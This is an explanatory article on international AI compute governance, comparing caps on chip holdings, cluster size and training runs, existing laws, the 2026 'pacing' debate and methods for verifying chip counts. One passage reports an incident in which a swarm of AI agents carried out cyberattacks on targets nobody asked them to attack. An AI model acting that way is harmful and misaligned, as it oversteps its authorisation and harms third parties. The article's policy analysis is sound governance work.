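# Limiting AI chips and cluster size versus limiting individual training runs

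## What can be limited: chips, clusters or training runs?

Proposed international limits on AI computing would have states restrict either the hardware used to build and run advanced AI systems or the amount of computation that goes into any one system. The proposals mostly respond to fears of catastrophe, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping to design weapons. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and observes that such agreements largely rely on controlling hardware.

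Hardware attracts this attention because it is the most tangible ingredient of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons. Developers of leading systems need large amounts of computing power, and big installations are hard to overlook. Chips, unlike data or algorithms, cannot be copied across a border, so a supplier can withhold them. Their capacity is measurable, and a single company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. A training run shares fewer of these properties, because it is a calculation that satellites cannot photograph and customs officers cannot stop. Much of the choice between limiting chips and limiting training runs depends on that difference.

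### Chips, clusters and the stages of training

An AI chip is a processor that does a large number of multiplications and additions at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia's H100 is still the usual standard of comparison, although newer products have overtaken it.

A model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

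Many chips can train one model together only if they exchange data quickly. One reason is that large models must be split across chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 25 chips. The other reason is that chips working through different parts of the data must combine their adjustments to the weights before they continue, or they would end up with different models. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle while they wait. NVIDIA therefore gives the H100 direct links to neighbouring chips that carry 900 gigabytes per second, and sells separate networking to connect servers.

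A cluster is a set of chips connected so that they can work as one system. A legal definition has to be more precise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats chips as networked if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network. The third test matters because low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally, doesn't require fast links.

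Post-training follows pretraining and refines the model by training it on selected examples or rewarding it for good answers (reinforcement learning). Inference is using the finished model to produce answers or actions. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, since January 2025 developers have gained more from post-training and from extra computation during inference than from larger models alone. The same chips can serve every stage, so a limit on hardware affects all of them, while a limit on training doesn't restrict inference.

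### Three caps

A **holdings cap** limits the total AI computing hardware that a state, or everyone within its territory, may possess. A **cluster cap** limits how much AI hardware anyone may place or network together to work as one system. A **run cap** limits the total computation used to train any single model.

Negotiators of a holdings cap must decide whose chips count. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, separates the computing power that developers use from what they own. The two can differ widely when companies rent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can get around checks on hardware by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. A cap on chips within a state's borders would miss the chips that its companies rent abroad and count those that foreigners rent inside the country.

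The difficulty with capping training runs is defining where one model's training begins and ends. Without clear rules, a developer could split one large run into several smaller ones and declare each separately. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes rules for what to count. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the total includes the original training as well as the new. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, the larger model's training also counts. Discarded trial models do not count.

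All three caps are prohibitions. A **monitoring threshold** instead lets someone exceed a set size if they declare the hardware or training run and accept oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, training above 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) may place a model in the "systemic risk" class, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains. The developer must then notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but may continue training. Proposals often combine the two kinds of rule, with a lower figure that triggers oversight and a higher one that nobody may exceed.

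### Units of measurement

Caps on training runs and caps on hardware need different units. The size of a training run is measured in **FLOP**, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. The speed of a chip is measured in **FLOP/s**, or floating-point operations per second. A chip has no fixed total because it can keep calculating for as long as it has power and does not break. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can state its threshold in either unit. Aguirre's plan uses both, with thresholds of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running it.

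Chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit numbers, but with less precision. Manufacturers also often quote speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is the sparse figure. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, about 989 trillion, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's technical notes on the chip. The speed without sparsity in 8-bit arithmetic is about 1,979 trillion.

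An **H100-equivalent** is the speed of one H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. Inspectors can use it to add up chips of different makes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* instead converts chips by their 8-bit speed, so a chip that is unusually fast at 8-bit work counts for more there than under a 16-bit rule. A treaty that set its limit on one scale and took its chip inventory from the other would miscount such chips.

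**Total Processing Performance** (TPP), the measure used in US export controls, multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. This largely removes the problem. For the H100, TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic the speed doubles while the length halves, so the score hardly changes. TPP can also be added across chips. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, requires exporters of AI chips to state the total TPP of each item on a licence application.

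None of these units captures everything that makes hardware useful, which also depends on memory, link speed and software. Jason Li of Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A cap on holdings measured in H100-equivalents would have reflected only the 2.6-times increase.

Number length creates a loophole for run caps too. If the rules converted all work to 16-bit equivalents, a developer who switched to 8-bit arithmetic could perform twice as many operations under the same cap. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

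### How hardware and training runs are related

One identity connects the caps:

> training computation = number of chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak achieved × time

The number of chips counts only those used for the run, which may be far fewer than a state owns. Peak speed is the dense figure for the number format the run uses. The fraction of peak is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on low-communication training that uses the same identity, cites systems research that reached 50% of peak even for models with a trillion weights. Time is the length of the run in seconds.

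Scher and colleagues' treaty draft would require monitoring of clusters larger than sixteen H100s. A cluster of exactly sixteen would take about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so sixteen have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At 40% of peak they achieve 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the run would take about two and a half years.

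The same calculation for larger groups, again with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, gives these times:

| H100s at work | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

The right-hand column is roughly the scale of the industry's largest training runs in 2025. Those runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the International AI Safety Report's estimate, cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

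A training run's total compute depends on how long it lasts as well as on the hardware, so a limit on hardware limits the run only if something also limits time. Even sixteen chips can exceed any compute threshold if they keep working long enough. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months (the range is 6 to 14 months) are not worthwhile for commercial developers, because a developer who starts later can get a better result with better chips and methods. But that reasoning assumes that chips and methods keep improving. An agreement that slowed both would weaken the commercial reason to keep runs short, and a government with a secret programme might never have cared about it. Using more favourable assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak performance), Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. They call this "somewhat impractical",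 which suggests that the time required would discourage such a run but not prevent it.

The second is that a run cap places no limit on hardware. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a state with a million H100s could complete about 12,000 permitted runs a year, or train nothing and use every chip for inference. Holdings that large are plausible, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If the state then decided to break the agreement, it would already have the hardware. With 100,000 of its chips joined in one cluster, it could complete a run a hundred times the cap in about a month.

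A cap on cluster size falls between a limit on chips and a limit on training runs. It slows any run that stays inside one cluster, but it lets a state own any number of clusters.

### Criteria for comparing the caps

The first criterion is verifiability, meaning whether a rival state can confirm that the others are keeping to the cap, and how much they must reveal in the process. Counting hardware is a different task from checking calculations, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even basic facts such as the location or capacity of hardware can give away strategic secrets. The second criterion is durability. A fixed number of chips permits more computation as chips get faster, unless the cap is adjusted for speed, and a fixed number of FLOP yields a more capable model as algorithms improve.

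The limits differ in which dangerous activities remain open to a state that fully complies. A cap on individual training runs aims to limit the creation of more powerful models, while a cap on chip holdings also limits how many copies of an existing model a state can run. But a cap on holdings also restricts permitted uses, because the chips that train a dangerous model can also serve a hospital, a weather office or a software company.

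The last criterion is acceptability to states, which depends partly on how much AI hardware each state already has. Under a strict holdings cap, states with a large share of the world's AI hardware would have to give some of it up or stop adding to it. States with few chips would give up little at first, but they would lose the chance to catch up if the cap froze existing shares.

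## Which limits have been proposed or adopted?

Of the five proposals compared here, four cap the size of training runs and one limits new data centres. None sets a number of chips that a state may own, although in 2025 the United States issued numerical limits on other countries' chip imports. The strictest proposal is the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Andrea Miotti and colleagues have a similar aim in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Aguirre sets out his plan in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" for AI hardware in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). The venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes the limit on data centres in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*.

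Existing laws are milder and set monitoring thresholds instead of caps.

| Proposal or law | What it forbids | What it allows under conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP; groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training above 10^27 FLOP; speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s | Frontier development inside one international body |
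| Keep the Future Human | More than 10^27 FLOP behind any output; operating a system above 10^20 FLOP/s | Models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, if the developer reports them |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Use of AI hardware under licence |
| Wenger, in Continuations | New data centres beyond an agreed number of gigawatts | Sites of a gigawatt or more, if the state declares them |
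| EU AI Act | Nothing because of size alone | Training above 10^25 FLOP |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing because of size alone | Training above 10^26 operations |
| SAFE AI Act (US discussion draft) | Capability growth faster than a limit the government may set | Frontier development with government evaluators inside the company |

### Proposals for hard limits

The treaty draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it and get approval, and the treaty's governing body could pause it. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, including post-training of models that existed before the treaty. People could keep using those older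 models even if their original training exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit. Negotiators could write exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The draft would require anyone with a group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a facility open to inspectors. This is a monitoring threshold, not a cluster cap, and it doesn't limit the size or number of these facilities.

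A cluster too small to meet the hardware threshold can still reach the training threshold. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. The owner would be legally required to declare that run, but no inspector would monitor the chips. Lowering the hardware threshold would not help much, because MIRI already doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen chips.

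MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips.

MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, so it chose its limit of 10^24 FLOP out of caution. Scaling laws are measured relationships between training computation and a model's prediction error, but prediction error is a poor guide to practical abilities, and the laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore set the limit below the computation used to train two models that were near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A training run at the limit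 would cost around a million dollars.

MIRI also chose a low figure because it expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing, which is more than either of those two models used. The treaty would restrict research on algorithms to slow further gains, but stronger models released before it was signed would remain legal to use.

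Higher thresholds are easier to monitor, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI acknowledges that it gave little weight to this consideration. It set its lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, as a single H100 would need nearly ten months to perform that much computation.

*A Narrow Path* puts its run cap a thousand times higher than the treaty draft does, at 10^27 FLOP, and adds a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, equal to about 10,000 H100s. If the speed limit covers all the hardware working on a run, dividing one figure by the other gives the shortest time in which anyone could reach the cap:

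> 10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds, or about three years

That is at full speed. At 40% of peak, the run would take about eight years, giving inspectors a long time to notice a facility working towards a forbidden model. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, so commercial developers would stop far sooner. In nine months at 40% of peak, the facility would complete roughly 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of what the run cap permits. The speed limit would therefore be the one that constrained companies, and the run cap would matter mainly for a government willing to train for years. None of this holds if the speed limit applies only to finished models, because then it would not lengthen training.

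Aguirre's speed limit applies to running a model, not training it. It caps each AI system at 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to about 100,000 H100s, though governments could adjust the figure. A developer with a million H100s running at 40% of peak could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run, the size Aguirre uses, in about a month, compared with 116 days at the capped speed, and then operate the model within the limit. On its own, the limit also doesn't restrict how many copies of the system a company can run.

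One enforcement method in Keep the Future Human would come closer to a cluster cap. Manufacturers could build chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit how many could work together.

Both plans aim to prevent superintelligence, but Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, partly because his plan also relies on other rules. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, and regulators would license powerful models in tiers. The cap is a backstop to those rules, and when Aguirre wrote, no existing model had been trained with that much computation. MIRI's plan has no such rules for handling a model that turns out to be dangerous after training, so its threshold has to be low enough to prevent such a model from being trained.

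Al Ramiah and colleagues set their limit between the two, at 10^25 FLOP. They would enforce it partly through tamper-proof FLOP limits in the hardware, and would also restrict chip production and exports. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, but there it only triggers duties, so it is hard to judge how strict a rule is from its threshold alone.

Wenger's proposal is the closest of the five to a holdings cap, but it limits electrical power instead of chips. The United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each could build. States would declare sites of a gigawatt or more, which are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. Other countries could join and might receive permission to build more to serve their own populations. Wenger argues that AI systems that improve their successors will need huge additions of hardware, so even a coarse limit on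 construction would cause a significant delay.

Continuations does not specify how many gigawatts, although the number would matter a great deal. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If servers, networking and cooling double that, one gigawatt supports roughly 700,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. A limit on additional sites would therefore restrict only growth, not today's training runs. It would also not restrict growth inside existing buildings, where an owner can replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same power.

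### Laws that attach duties to large runs

Like the EU's AI Act, two American state laws use the size of a training run to decide which developers face extra rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

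Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If a law imposes duties on models above that threshold, this growth means more paperwork and more work for regulators. A ban at the same level would stop nearly all of those models, which helps explain why legislatures have accepted the threshold as a trigger for duties but not as a cap.

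The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. To limit capability growth, regulators would have to decide how to measure capabilities, a problem that MIRI chose FLOP to avoid.

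### The call for a slowdown in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define "pacing" as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. A cap on hardware or training runs is only one possible way to do this.

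Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He warned that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage.

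Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. None of the steps specifies a number of chips or a training run size, and Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training.

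Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. A company could keep such commitments on access and standards while buying as many chips as it liked. President Trump pushed back against a slowdown.

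Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. ABC News reports that he compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. The comparison fits a cap on chip holdings better than his own proposal, because inspectors can count chips, as they can missiles, but can't count a rate of improvement.

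In November, Amodei (2026) made the speed limit more concrete in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. The government could also block training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Such an order could stop a single training run because of its assessed danger, not the size of the run. Amodei still considered a full stop or pause neither feasible nor desirable.

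Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period of its own, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project:

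| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland thinks two or three days is somewhat too low. The estimate is for a postponed run, not a permanent cap on run size, but it still gives a reason to doubt that holding back one run achieves much if the same chips stay available for research.

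Amodei's plan would limit China's access to hardware by keeping American export controls in place while the United States negotiates with China on safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies three bills that Amodei backs for restraining China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Restrictions on what China can buy would not limit how many chips the United States holds, unlike a cap on both countries.

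In November the policy writer Anton Leicht complained that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to put it into practice. Leicht (2026) warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that policymakers would otherwise choose a flawed version. Several competing definitions appeared that month, and none limits the hardware a company owns or the size of a single training run.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing used for research on more capable models. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing among customers, safety work and research, and independent auditors would check these disclosures. In their example, a company goes from using 64% of its computing for capabilities research to using 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI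 rapidly improves itself, by a year. They expect that to be too short and would use the time to negotiate something more durable. Because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubled its hardware could still double its computing for capabilities research.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a cap on research computing as equally good as or slightly better than a delay in using new models. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap would slow research immediately and the delay would have more effect in the long run.

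OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One advantage over a run cap is that a developer who improved its algorithms would reach the limit sooner instead of getting a stronger model from the same FLOP. However, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that the measure can be manipulated. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". It would do worse at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

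## How could inspectors count a state's chips and clusters?

To check a holdings cap, inspectors would keep an account for each state:

> chips held = opening stock + chips made at home + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Inspectors could track new chips through factory production records and customs records. The chips a state already has when the cap takes effect are harder to count, because inspectors would have to rely mainly on information from the state that the cap restricts.

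Inspectors could count a state's chips by tracking them from the factory to their owners, or by searching the country for the data centres that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on tracking, because few companies make AI chips, while secret data centres may be hard to find and low-communication training could let many modest-sized sites train a model together. They also recommend monitoring data centres as a second check.

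### Declaring the existing stock

Each state would first declare its AI chips by model, number, owner and site. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think such visits could start immediately, because they require access but no new technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also expects verification to start with methods such as self-reporting, since sophisticated checks built into the chips would take a few years to develop and spread.

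The declaration would need a fixed date and a rule for chips in storage or transit. At the end of 2025 Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, according to Epoch AI. Chips can also wait weeks or months after delivery before a data centre first uses them. The declaration would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a state's stock grew at that rate, a six-month-old declaration would omit more than a third of the stock.

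Outsiders can already check part of such a declaration. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from vendors' revenue and average prices, then divides them among buyers using company statements and analysts' reports. Koopmanschap and Barten use the resulting data, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents (78%) are attributed to a named company. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, so declarations from a few companies would cover most chips.

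Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million have other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million as well, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Finding AI chips is harder than finding out who owns them. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the world's AI chips, although that project looked only for large facilities. Enforcing a cap on the chips within a state's territory requires knowing where they are, and Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which country a company keeps its chips in.

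These estimates can also be wrong by amounts that would matter to a treaty. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, an error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Inspectors with access to sales records should do better, but they would start from the same incomplete information.

### Following new chips from the factory

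New chips are easier to count because few companies make their main parts. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks the supply of both, along with the advanced packaging that joins them. TSMC dominates die manufacturing and packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory for leading chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) compares this with the nuclear trade. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

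Inspectors could compare different suppliers' records. If the memory makers shipped enough stacks for a million chips and the packaging plant reported making only 900,000, defects and spare parts might explain the difference, but the plant would have to show inspectors the defective and spare parts.

Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier in a registry, then recording every change of custody and auditing chips at random. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations.

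Inspectors can audit a register of chips by checking a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips are missing and inspectors look for 300 chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the register hardly affects this result. However, this audit cannot detect chips that were never registered.

Between visits, cameras and numbered seals on server racks could show whether anyone had removed equipment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that monitoring hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also the standard nuclear inspectors use.

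Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places would send a message to the chip and time its reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that arrives within that time must come from a chip less than 100 kilometres away. This would reveal only a general location and would not require inspectors to enter the building. But Scher and Thiergart warn that chips probably need better protection against tampering first, and existing chips would need an added processor.

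### Searching for undeclared sites

A registry of new chips cannot reveal old ones that a state left out of its declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outsiders could find these undeclared chips. They used published data on buildings, cooling equipment and power use to assess how each detection method in the eight proposals would perform at facilities ranging from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100.

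According to one analysis, satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. This combination is unusual, because only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

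A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single piece of open research, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The figure also depends on nobody trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think those at the upper end would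 be hard to hide.

Even the smaller figure, 10,000 H100s, is enough to exceed some of the proposed run caps quickly. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, these chips would pass the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, but they would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Electricity records could also help inspectors find data centres, which draw a steady load day and night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too, and 137 cryptocurrency mines have been identified in the United States alone. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection but found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm.

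Power is also an imprecise way to count chips at a known site. Epoch AI's figures for the cloud company CoreWeave imply about 680 H100s per megawatt of computing equipment. Its figures for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which uses newer chips, imply 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. An inspector who knew the power but not the chip model could therefore be wrong by about a quarter.

### Which steps need consent?

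When satellite images or power records raise suspicion, inspectors have to enter the site to check. A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site that the inspectors choose, whether or not the state has declared it. Six of the eight proposals include such inspections. A state would agree to them when it signed the treaty, but its officials could still refuse entry, and the other parties could conclude from a refusal only that something might be wrong.

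Koopmanschap and Barten identify the access needed for satellites, aircraft and power records. The other entries below follow from how each step works.

| Step | Whose cooperation it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Opening declaration | The inspected state | What the state admits to holding |
| Tracing new chips | States that host chip, memory and packaging plants | Production and first buyers |
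| Registry and random audits | The inspected state and chip owners | Whether registered chips are still in place |
| Site visits, seals and cameras | The inspected state | Exact numbers at known sites |
| Satellite images | Nobody | Most sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Aircraft | The state that controls the airspace | Closer detail of building exteriors |
| Power records | Electricity companies | Large, steady loads |
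| Challenge inspections | The inspected state, in advance and on the day | Whether a suspect building holds chips |

A state that imports all its chips cannot stop foreign suppliers from reporting their sales, but it can prevent anyone from checking where the chips went. Methods that don't need the state's consent work only on large sites. The steps that need the most consent would also reveal the most to its rivals.

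### Why a low cap needs a better opening count

If inspectors traced all new chips, a state's hidden stock could not grow. But tracing would not correct the original error, and how much that error matters depends on the cap. The table compares a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, about half the world stock in Epoch AI's data, with a cap of 500,000.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of a 10 million cap | Share of a 500,000 cap |
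|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 20% |
| 660,000 | 6.6% | 132% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 200% |

The first row represents about the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. The third row is Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A state that hid that many would gain little under the high cap, but under the low cap it could hold more than twice the permitted number.

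If the cap is meant to preserve a balance between states, these percentages matter most, and a fairly rough count is enough under a high cap. The absolute number of hidden chips matters more if the cap is meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, whatever share of the cap it represented. A strict cap aimed at preventing such models would therefore need the most accurate opening count, and it would make any hidden chips more valuable to the state that had them.

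### Smuggled chips and domestic production

American export controls have already tested how well a supplier can trace its chips after the first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

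The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they added up the chips allegedly diverted in public reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false claims and undetected cases. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which they combined. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, since they considered detection rates from 10% to 80%.

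That range is too wide to expose a false declaration. Suppose China declared smuggled chips equivalent to 300,000 H100s, and the United States suspected 1.6 million. Epoch AI's evidence would fit either number, and the difference is more than twice the lower cap in the table.

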